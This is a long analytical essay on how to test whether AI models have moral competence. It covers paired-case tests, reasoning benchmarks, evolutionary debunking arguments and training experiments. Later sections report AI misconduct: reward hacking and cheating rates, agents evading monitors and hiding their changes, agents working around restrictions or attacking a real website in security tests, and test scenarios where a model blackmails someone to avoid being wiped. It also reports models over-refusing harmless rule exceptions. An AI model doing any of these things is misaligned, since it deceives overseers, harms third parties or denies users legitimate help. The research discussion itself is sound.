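No theorem about computation prevents a machine from judging promises well, so we have to test a particular machine to find out whether it does. The obvious test is to ask it moral questions and judge its answers. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's UAB Reporter (2026) that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the Ethicist column in the New York Times.

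But a language model has been trained on a huge amount of moral advice, and might give good answers by imitating it. That makes it hard to tell real moral reasoning from an imitation that gives the same answers. Julia Haas, May and their colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities call this the facsimile problem. In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, they distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, but he says future ones might.

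Such an imitation should be easier to detect than a philosophical zombie, because a system that imitates a finite amount of writing will probably make mistakes in situations nobody has written about. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to invent cases that no model has seen, and design them so that a model can't succeed by guessing what people want to hear. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. A model that relied on what people write about incest might object for reasons that don't apply.

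They also want testers to repeat each case in different words and formats. Researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Finally, testers should vary both the details that matter morally and those that don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent system should take the party into account. It should ignore whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

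### Cases that differ in one detail

The carer's promise shows how to build such a test:

1. Write a base case with a fairly clear verdict. The patient has asked the carer to keep his diagnosis secret, he has not changed his mind, and his daughter asks about it on Monday. The carer should not tell her.
2. Write a twin that changes one morally irrelevant detail. The daughter asks on Tuesday. The verdict should hold.
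3. Write another twin that changes one relevant detail. The patient has changed his mind and is happy for his daughter to know. The verdict should move.
4. Put each version to the system several times, in a fresh conversation each time.

The details of twin cases need care. Replacing a broken hip with Huntington's disease gives the daughter a stake in the diagnosis, because Huntington's is hereditary. The twins should also be nearly identical in length and wording, or the system may react to differences in the writing rather than to the changed fact.

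Testers need both kinds of twin because each catches a different error. In the invented example below, four systems each judge 200 base cases, each with one irrelevant twin and one relevant twin.

| System | Verdict wrongly moved | Verdict wrongly stayed | Moved when relevant, minus moved when irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "keep the secret" | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 0% − 0% = 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 50% − 50% = 0 |
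| Cautious model | 6 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 40% − 3% = 37 points |
| Jumpy model | 50 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 90% − 25% = 65 points |

The system with one fixed answer never makes the first kind of error, so a tester who checked only for stability would rank it first. Adding the two errors together can also mislead. If the tester had used 360 irrelevant twins and 40 relevant ones, the system with one fixed answer would be wrong in 40 of 400 pairs, while the jumpy model would be wrong in 94 at the same error rates. The last column avoids this problem because the fixed answer and the coin both score zero whatever the mix of relevant and irrelevant twins.

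The jumpy model may also be less sensitive to days of the week than it looks. If it changes its verdict in 40 of 200 pairs when it gets exactly the same case twice, most of its 50 errors are noise. Lazar calls a system consistent if it gives the same answer to the same case, robust if irrelevant changes don't affect its answer, and coherent if its answers to relevantly different cases make sense together. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. In 52 of them researchers compared verdicts with a reference answer, and in 28 they looked at consistency across similar cases or repeated questions.

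One of Lazar's own studies found that some models give a nearly fixed answer to requests for help in getting round a rule. In some of the requests his group wrote, helping would harm nobody, and either the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate or the user had a good claim to an exception. In others, a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was just as undiscriminating but leaned towards helping, even with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were noticeably better at telling the cases apart. Lazar blames the way developers train the models to defer to rules, not a lack of ability. He may be right, but such a model used in a hospital would still refuse to tell the daughter after her father had agreed.

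Coherence can also be a matter of degree. In another study, Lazar and two colleagues took 100 statements and wrote seven progressively better versions of each, for example from saving one patient to saving many. The models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time. They then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times over. If their choices were coherent, a better version would win at least as often as a worse one. The best models met this standard 70% to 80% of the time, and a model trained only to predict text met it 10% of the time. So a model can rank two outcomes in the expected order and still not apply that ranking reliably when it compares them with something else.

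### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

In paired cases, the system still gets nearly all the relevant facts in a few sentences. A carer has to pick them out from a day full of messages about lunch, parking and physiotherapy. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost no evaluations required models to do this. By their count, only one of the 69 evaluations gave models a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether models could tell when they needed more information.

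Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to test both. Six language models and a group of ordinary people read short cases. They listed the morally relevant features, explained how important each was and why it mattered, reached a judgement, and named any further information that could affect that judgement. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers, without knowing that some came from machines, and chose the better one on each of these five points.

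The first experiment used twelve published cases. In one, a technology reviewer must decide whether to criticise a product that she finds "potentially harmful to users", a phrase that more or less identifies what matters. The models did at least as well as people on all five points. GPT-4o was the best at picking out relevant features, with a score equivalent to beating the human answer about 58% of the time.

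For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used twelve unpublished cases, removed morally loaded words, added irrelevant details and also recruited professional philosophers. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of relevant features would beat an ordinary person's only about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people, and the other three models did about as well. Four models had been better than people at naming missing information in the first experiment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash was better in the second.

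The reversal is hard to interpret because the second set of cases differed from the first in several ways. The models may have struggled with the irrelevant details, relied on loaded words that the second set lacked, or done well earlier only because they had seen the published cases in training. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each case, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical person would give. The philosophers did no better than anyone else, perhaps because ordinary people are as good at this as philosophers, or because the people comparing the answers couldn't recognise expertise.

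Testers also need to check whether a system asks for missing information when it matters. A good carer would want to know whether the illness is hereditary before deciding about the pregnant daughter. But a system that always asked for more information would do well on every case where something was missing, so testers need to pair these cases with ones where nothing is missing.

### Scoring the reasoning

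Another approach is to score how a model reasons rather than what it concludes. The largest test of this kind is *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from 3 (critically important) to −3 (critically damaging). Suppose the promise case had three criteria: the answer mentions the promise (3), mentions the daughter's fear (2) and advises lying to her (−3). An answer that mentioned the promise, ignored the fear and didn't advise lying would earn 3 points for the promise and 3 for not advising lying, which is 6 of the 8 available points, or 75%.

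Another language model marked mainly the intermediate reasoning that models write before they answer. Across 14 models, the reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying what mattered and 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked the possibility that chess players who rely on an AI tutor might stop thinking for themselves and lose tournaments. Scores were almost unrelated to the models' performance in mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

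A low score is hard to interpret because it is not clear what a good score would be. To check the criteria, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write essays of about 500 words on 30 of the cases, and the best essays averaged 0.53 to 0.55. That is equivalent to about 77% if the scores use the published formula, which runs from −1 to 1, or about 54% if they are simple proportions. Either way, the best essays left out much of what other experts had listed. In addition, companies often release only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a low score may mean that the summary was short.

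Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, went further and argued that the low scores came mostly from the test. The experts had listed everything a good answer might mention, whereas the models had simply been answering. So Zhu and Lazar gave the models the experts' task of writing criteria, and measured how much of the experts' lists the models' lists contained. The table shows results for 100 cases:

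| Model | Score for its ordinary answer | Share of experts' points in its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also found that many of the experts' criteria broke the experts' own instructions because they were too specific or combined two requirements. After GPT-5.4 rewrote 44% of the criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them, the models' average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

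Zhu and Lazar are right that a missing point doesn't show that a model can't reason. Someone who explains to the daughter why the carer must keep quiet has no reason to mention all twenty considerations. But the last two rows of the table are a problem for their view. The list from Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, captured nearly as much as the best models' lists did. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge. It may equally show that any long enough list of moral considerations will include most of those on someone else's. The experts also missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of the experts', but nearly three-fifths of the points the experts missed were about practical wisdom, framing or humility, which fit almost any dilemma.

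The rewritten criteria have a similar weakness. Two language models decided what was too specific, and afterwards the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% while GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%. A test on which such different models score almost the same is of little use for measuring how they differ. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't show whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons, or whether the model reached its judgement for the right sort of reasons.

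### Reconstructing a moral argument

The format of a test can also hide what models can do. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reason from moral principles, and not only share people's values. They took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and asked models to supply either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. One argument starts from the claim that it is not irrational to refuse to plug oneself into a machine that guarantees a lifetime of pleasure, and concludes that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

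Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of a model's claims that are correct) with recall (the share of correct claims that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that offers four conclusions, one of them right, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.4, even though it found the right conclusion. Kierans and colleagues noticed that models often offered wrong conclusions alongside the right one. Models also lost points when they split one premise into two correct halves and the marking program failed to match them.

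The researchers then tried different instructions on five newer models. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the instructions that suited it best, but this comparison is generous because the researchers chose those instructions after seeing the results. When all five models received the same instructions, their average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

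So the low scores arose partly because the models misinterpreted what the researchers wanted. But the higher scores don't show that the models reasoned. When Kierans and colleagues removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, most models did about as well or better, which suggests the models had already learned these famous arguments. The researchers call the task a proxy and say it doesn't show whether a model can apply a theory to a new case. Deriving the conclusion about the carer's promise to the dishonest son would be a closer test of that ability.

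### Whether mature reasoning is only a style

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that models have learned to sound morally mature without being so. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in six stages. People at the lowest stages think about punishment and their own interests, those at the middle stages about rules and others' approval, and those at the highest about social contracts and universal principles. Thirteen models answered six dilemmas, including one about a broken promise, and a language model assigned each answer to a stage.

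The models' reasoning was at stage 5 or 6 in 86% of answers, compared with about 20% for people, whose most common stage is 4. The stage hardly changed with the dilemma, the size of the model or the instructions. Some models also gave reasons from the top stages for choices that seemed to belong to stage 3 or 4, a mismatch Kasat and colleagues call "moral decoupling". More broadly, they hypothesize that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it, because training rewards answers that mention rights and universal principles. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

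The hypothesis is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it. Kohlberg described how children's moral reasoning develops, and a system that learned from adults' writing has no obvious need to pass through the earlier stages. Reaching the same stage on six dilemmas also doesn't mean giving the same answer to them, since a good Kantian would appeal to principles in all six. The mismatch between reasons and choices would be more serious, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife, and someone at any of the six stages could tell him to steal it or not to. Even on Kasat and colleagues' measure, most models' reasons and choices broadly agreed.

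A better test of whether a model is only repeating moral language would check whether its verdicts follow from the reasons it gives. For example, if a model's answer is that a carer must not tell a patient's daughter about his condition because he has a right to decide who knows, its verdict should change if he decides that she may know, but not if she only becomes more upset.

### Whether models can now perceive what matters

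Until about mid-2022, Lazar thought it fanciful that any AI system would have even slight normative competence, mainly because none could perceive the morally relevant features of a situation. In his 2026 assessment, he says that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person and appear to have the perceptual abilities that once seemed out of reach.

Lazar's main evidence is a larger successor to Kilov and colleagues' experiments. His group generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. They asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated chat or other distractions. The lists hardly changed. Because each case served as its own control, this is a cleaner test of distraction than the earlier comparison between two sets of cases. A very small model did badly, so the task was not trivial.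 But the comparison measures whether a model's two lists agree, so a model that overlooked the same fact both times would do well. Lazar admits that the test may not be hard enough to separate good models from better ones.

He also gives the strongest criticism of his own conclusion. Whoever condenses a real situation into fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the noticing. The writer decided to include the promise and leave out the colour of the curtains, and any noise is added around a story that someone has already composed. To go further, his group has labelled 190 first-person video clips, but it has no human scores for comparison, and he makes no definite claim about how well models reason from what they see. *MM-SCALE* found that older vision-language models often described a picture without basing their verdict on it. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an undated review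 from Lazar's MINT Lab, called moral perception a weak point, although it covers older models.

A model can also list a feature without giving it the right weight. Zhu and Lazar report a study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Both results could be right if a model lists the same features whatever the mood of the surrounding text but lets that mood affect its verdict. The evidence therefore supports Lazar's claim well for finding the relevant facts in a written description, but much less well for noticing them in a day's messages or basing judgements on them.

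### From what models say to what they do

All these tests depend on what models write when asked about a case. Even in these written answers, a model's general statements can be a poor guide to its judgements about particular cases. MINT Lab describes a study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 filled in a questionnaire about their moral values and then judged concrete cases. The values people endorsed explained 17% to 38% of the variation in their judgements, compared with 1% to 10% for the models. Both models are now very old, so the study shows that such a gap can exist but does not measure its size in current models.

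Harvard's Ash Center reports another mismatch. Models said they found tragic choices difficult but nearly always chose the same way, whereas people who are truly torn choose more or less at random. The researchers accuse the models of "shedding crocodile tears", which is a little unfair, because someone can find a choice painful every time and still always make it the same way. But the mismatch is a good reason not to treat a model's expressions of anguish as evidence of how it decides.

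Conduct is easier to measure now that models carry out long tasks on their own. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, which include 25 scenarios for reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

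The rates depend heavily on the tasks. On CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 was again among the most honest models, but it had an 11% chance of cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 39% for the next best model, and 75% or more for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Good conduct in one area also doesn't guarantee good conduct in another. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models were among the hardest to mislead with instructions hidden in a prompt, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the bottom for reward hacking.

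Models have also misbehaved outside such tests. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company had already disclosed more serious incidents from security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

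None of these figures by itself measures a gap between judgement and conduct. A model that cheats in half its tasks might defend what it did if asked. To find a gap, testers have to ask the same model whether the same shortcut is acceptable, ideally in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't affect its conduct.

### Why a model might cheat when it knows better

Suppose a client asks an agent for a three-dimensional model of a chair, and the agent uses an image generator to fake a picture of one. Agents in an earlier test by the Center for AI Safety did much the same. Suppose too that the agent condemns such fakery whenever anyone asks. There are at least three possible explanations:

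- **Missed relevance.** The agent has an adequate understanding of honesty, but during the task it did not register that the client needed a real model.
- **Weak motivation.** It registered this, but the prospect of a good score had more influence on what it did.
- **No grasp.** It can produce the right sentences about honesty, but nothing in how it judges or acts depends on what makes faking wrong.

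The agent's behaviour in one task fits all three. Testers can separate them by changing the task one detail at a time, as with paired cases:

| Change to the task | Missed relevance | Weak motivation | No grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention that the client will build the chair from the file | It stops faking | It goes on faking | It goes on faking |
| Give an honest "I couldn't do this" the same score | It may go on faking | It stops faking | It may stop, but only because the score changed |
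| Say that the client only wants a picture | It openly sends a picture | It openly sends a picture | It may still pass the picture off as a model |

Testers need the third row because the second can't distinguish weak motivation from a lack of grasp. An agent that understands what is wrong with faking should see that a picture is fine when the client wants one. Real agents will seldom fit one column. They may miss what matters in one task, then notice it but ignore it in the next.

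The wording of any reminder also matters. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. But an agent that stops cheating when told to may only be obeying. A reminder that the client will build from the file gives the agent the reason and leaves it to work out what to do. If the agent then improves, that is better evidence of understanding.

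Concealment is another clue. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. An agent that hides what it has done has probably noticed that someone would object. That counts against the first explanation, but it doesn't show that the agent thinks the act is wrong. Mazeika suggests that training may accidentally teach models to evade monitors because evasion helps them get their reward, and an agent could learn to do that without any idea of why people object. A strict internalist would add that an agent with no motivation at all to be honest never judged that it should be honest.

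The attacks on real websites show how much can depend on what an agent takes to be the facts, since the same actions in a simulation would have harmed nobody. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, which counts against treating their conduct as an honest mistake. Researchers could repeat such a test in a sealed environment, each time giving stronger signs that the target is a real company. If the attacks stop once the signs are clear, the models had probably missed a fact that mattered to them. If a model states that the company is real and attacks it anyway, it has not missed that fact, so the explanation must be weak motivation or a lack of moral grasp.

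## Finding out what produces its right answers

Suppose the assistant program passes every test of what it notices, says and does. It keeps the father's secret while its promise stands, and tells his daughter once he releases it from the promise. We would still need to know why it gets these cases right, and whether the moral facts help explain that, before concluding that it grasps them. Philosophers ask the same about people, and some think that on a realist view people's right answers would be accidental.

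### Evolution and moral belief

People almost everywhere judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has helped them deserves help in return. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that natural selection explains such judgements well. Ancestors who saw kinship as a reason to attack someone would have left few descendants. Nobody inherits the belief that favours deserve repayment, so selection probably worked on simpler tendencies, shared with other animals, which then influenced what people came to believe. A chimpanzee seems to experience another's grooming as calling for something in return. If people had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill another man's children, and the children's mother might not hold it against them.

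Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Street asks them how those truths relate to the pressures that shaped our beliefs and argues that both possible answers fail.

If there is no relation, selection has shaped our beliefs without regard to the truth. Relying on them would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. Street argues that reflecting on our values and correcting them would not solve this problem, because reflection consists of testing some value judgements against others. If most of those judgements were unreliable to begin with, making them consistent won't bring anyone closer to the truth.

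If our evolved moral judgements are related to independent moral truths, the realist will probably say this is because recognising those truths helped our ancestors to survive. But a simpler hypothesis explains the same judgements. A reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling one's hand away, and the judgement that one should return favours links receiving help to giving it. The second link was useful whether or not the judgement was true. Street therefore thinks we should leave independent moral truths out of the explanation. She prefers an antirealist view, on which moral truths depend on our attitudes, which explains why the two are related. She doesn't conclude that all our moral beliefs are false.

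### Two realist answers

Realists can instead look for something that explains both the beliefs and the truths. If two clocks agree, one may control the other, or the same person may have set both. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) describes David Enoch's answer to the challenge as an explanation of the second kind, since a robust realist can't say that moral facts cause our beliefs or that our beliefs make up the moral facts. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, calls it a pre-established harmony. In outline:

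1. Survival is good, at least usually.
2. Selection favoured creatures that aimed at survival, and so inclined people to believe that survival is good.
3. The belief therefore matches the moral fact, although the fact did not produce the belief.

The first step assumes one of the beliefs that Street puts in doubt. This may be less of a fault than it looks, because an explanation of why eyesight is reliable also assumes facts that we know partly by sight, such as that our ancestors had to avoid cliffs. Dogramaci (2022) argues that, as far as philosophy can show, evolution can explain moral reliability as well as it explains perceptual reliability. But cliffs help to explain why we see well, since ancestors who failed to see them fell, whereas in Enoch's account the goodness of survival doesn't help to explain anyone's belief. His account also needs extending before it applies to the carer,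 because keeping a dying man's secret may not help anyone survive.

Thomas Nagel agrees with Street that moral realism is incompatible with the Darwinian account of moral judgement. According to Law & Liberty, he is sure that realism is true and concludes that the Darwinian account must be false. As noted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one can also argue from the truth of evolution to the falsity of realism, as Street does.

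In *Explaining Value*, Lott (2014) thinks that Nagel's real complaint differs from Street's. Nagel is less worried that our moral beliefs might be unreliable than that evolution, as biologists describe it, makes the existence of beings who recognise value a lucky accident. Nagel thinks the biologists' account leaves something out. Suppose someone types 3 + 5 into a pocket calculator and it displays 8. The movement of electrons explains why that figure appears, but to explain why the calculator gave the *right answer*, we also have to mention the algorithm and the designer who built a device to carry it out. Nagel wants a similar explanation of human moral judgement, and suggests that life developed partly because it leads to value and the recognition of value.

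Lott doubts that realism requires anything so drastic. He uses Michael Thompson's argument about living things. When a cell divides, it may be reproducing, as in an amoeba, or maintaining a body, as in a human being. Chemistry alone doesn't determine which, so we need to know what kind of creature it is. This is compatible with an ordinary Darwinian account of how amoebas and humans came about. Similarly, recognising a moral reason may be impossible to describe in terms of physics, even if evolution explains how creatures that can do it arose.

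### What a model inherits from people

Training a language model is also a kind of selection. The algorithm keeps changes that help the network predict text or earn rewards, whether or not its moral statements are then true. If human authors had evolved like lions, a model trained on their books would defend killing cubs, and nothing in its training would correct it. Street's argument therefore applies to the model twice, because the model's answers depend on what people believe, and those beliefs depend on what helped people's ancestors to reproduce.

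This limits what testers can learn from a model's agreement with people. Suppose people answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and a model agrees with them 95% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. On average, the model answers 86 correctly, because it repeats 85.5 of their right answers and differs from 0.5 of their wrong ones. If Street's sceptical conclusion holds and people answer only 30 correctly, the same model averages 32 correct answers. Its score against people's answers is 95% in both cases.

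On Enoch's view, the model may inherit people's reliability. It has no contact of its own with moral facts, but Enoch thinks the same is true of people, whose beliefs match those facts only because of a third factor. However, the model could inherit reliability only for beliefs it got from people. If training rewarded an agent for staying switched on, the agent might come to treat its own survival as good. Enoch's explanation would support that belief only if the machine's survival really were good.

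Nagel's calculator is a closer comparison. The weights explain why the model recommends silence, but not why silence is right. No designer gave it an algorithm for promises, so to explain its success we have to point to the people who wrote its training text, and then explain why they were right. If Nagel is correct that evolution can't fully explain why they were right, it can't fully explain the model's success either. The model's dependence on those writers makes its success derivative, as a child's is at first, but doesn't prove that it lacks understanding.

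The problem is smaller if human societies construct morality. Pock, Ye and Moore argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that a language model already grasps such constructions, including morality, gender and race, because of the kind of thing it is. They add that models without alignment training might help people develop better moral philosophy. Their argument helps less if moral facts depend on what idealised agents would accept, since people's writing may not reveal that.

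### Separating copying from understanding

The most direct way to check for copying is to look for the model's answers in its training data. Companies rarely publish that data, but the non-profit laboratory Ai2 does for its OLMo models. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which examines how moral reasoning differs between languages, used a tool called OLMoTrace to match phrases in one model's answers with its training text. Only a small part of the answers matched, mostly in the explanations rather than the final decisions. This is evidence against simple copying of passages, but the model could still be repeating a common opinion in new words, which no search for matching phrases can detect.

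A training experiment can reveal more, because researchers decide what the model learns. They could train three copies of one model on the same hospital cases. The first copy would get only the right replies, the second the same replies with good reasons, and the third the same replies with equally polished reasons taken from other cases. The researchers could then test all three on a case about a promise between business partners. If only the second copy improved on that case, it must have used the content of the reasons. If the third also improved, the improvement came from longer or more thoughtful-sounding answers.

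Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did something similar at Anthropic, although without the mismatched reasons. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one, an AI agent learns from emails that Kyle, who is about to wipe it, is having an affair. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different material, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

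| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second and third rows make the best comparison. The AI did the right thing in both sets of examples, but the examples with better reasoning had a much larger effect. The difference persisted when the researchers repeated some of the measurements with sets of 8,000 examples.

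The last row is more surprising because the training was unlike the test. In training, the users faced the dilemmas and the model only advised them, whereas in the test the model had to act on its own. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour in the test, but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

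The quality of the advice used for training mattered a great deal. Claude drafted replies and then rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the model trained on the first drafts misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no further training. Since the rewriting was meant to fit the replies to the constitution, quality here partly means agreement with it.

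The results could mean that the model learned why blackmail is wrong and applied this when it had to act, or that it learned what sort of character Claude is and behaved like that character. Two of the researchers' other findings favour the second explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The wrongness of blackmail doesn't depend on the blackmailer's name, so a model that answered because of what makes blackmail wrong should behave the same whatever the AI is called. Also, after training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers depending on whether someone asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

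Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments. Models that remembered the constitution better tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less. The researchers think this shows the models had partly internalised the document and not just memorised it. They caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit loopholes if its training rewarded that.

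### How far moral training carries over

The gains from training on cases like the test did not carry over to separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the gains from their better methods always will. They experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. The company has since used the methods on larger models and seen improvements, but the researchers have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and say the methods may work less well as models become more capable. Other companies, with different models and training, may get different results.

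In a study of whether models rank outcomes coherently, Lazar found that they were more coherent about subjects close to their alignment training than about others. He suspects that a model trained only to predict text is a mixture of billions of possible characters, and that further training strengthens one of them without making it reliable on every subject. The model may fall back on the mixture when a subject is unfamiliar. He has not yet tested this explanation.

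*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the problem. Models learn what words mean from the words around them, but the moral point of a remark often depends on what the speaker leaves unsaid. If the carer tells the daughter that her father is "having a good day", the words alone aren't enough to tell whether the carer is being kind or evasive. Liu and colleagues conclude that this severely limits how well current training methods generalise. The difficulty is real, but their argument doesn't explain why training on advice generalised so well.

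Rewarding good arguments does not reliably solve the problem either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments. It became more decisive, and its verdicts were more stable under reordering. But it also accepted users' framing of a situation more often and became worse at identifying the morals of fables. Someone who checked only the consistency of its verdicts would have thought it had improved. This is a small example of Street's point that reflection can make judgements fit together without making them more accurate.

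### Withholding moral text

Researchers could also test whether a model can go beyond what people wrote by withholding some of that writing from its training. For example, they could train a model only on text from before 1700, when few European writers condemned slavery. They could then tell it how slaves lived, ask what follows, and see whether it concludes that slavery is wrong. Models trained only on old text already exist, mainly for historical research. A convincing moral experiment would still have to overcome several difficulties.

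Modern ideas could get into the training data through editors' introductions, misdated books, or the examples that teach the model to answer questions. Old books also contain dissent. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery was contrary to nature, and in 1688 a group of Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against it by appealing to the Golden Rule. A model that condemned slavery might be repeating dissenters like these. Researchers could remove these passages, but they would probably miss some.

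Failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1700 than people have written since, so the model might reason badly because it had too little training data. A second model trained on the same amount of modern text would help researchers estimate how much of the failure was due to the lack of data. They should also ask the pre-1700 model to draw unfamiliar conclusions about other subjects. If it could do so but never drew unfamiliar moral conclusions, its difficulty would be with morality.

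Researchers could instead train a model on modern text after deleting every passage that calls something right, wrong, fair or cruel. They could then teach it the word "wrong" from twenty examples and test it on new cases. Moral opinion would survive in less obvious places, such as reports of criminal sentences and stories in which the villain loses. A stricter filter would remove these too, along with much of what the model needs to know about people. If a model trained on heavily filtered text still learned the word quickly, that would suggest that someone who understands harm, consent and expectation already has most of what they need to apply it. It wouldn't show that the model had discovered wrongness by itself, since people chose the twenty examples.

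In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) withheld only human moral labels, and only after pre-training. They used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which labels many cases, for example as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", by searching for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can each predict from the others. On two sets of moral questions, the resulting labels were more accurate than the answers of ordinary chatbots. Training a model on them worked at least as well as training it on human labels.

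Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning before anyone trains them to behave well. They have good evidence that the models contain an orderly pattern of moral judgements that resembles people's. But the models had already been trained on a vast amount of moral writing, and the researchers measured accuracy against human answers. If people's judgements were coherent but mistaken, the same method would probably recover the mistakes.

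### Reading and altering what a model represents

Researchers can also look inside the network. While a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to detect a property of the sentence from these numbers. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds the results, and adds a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

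Suppose a layer has only two activations. Two sentences about betrayal produce (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two neutral sentences produce (1, 1) and (0, 2). A probe with *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0 and *b* = −2 gives the sentences about betrayal scores of 1 and 2, and the neutral ones −1 and −2, so a positive score indicates betrayal. The weights (1, 0) define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving further in that direction raises the score.

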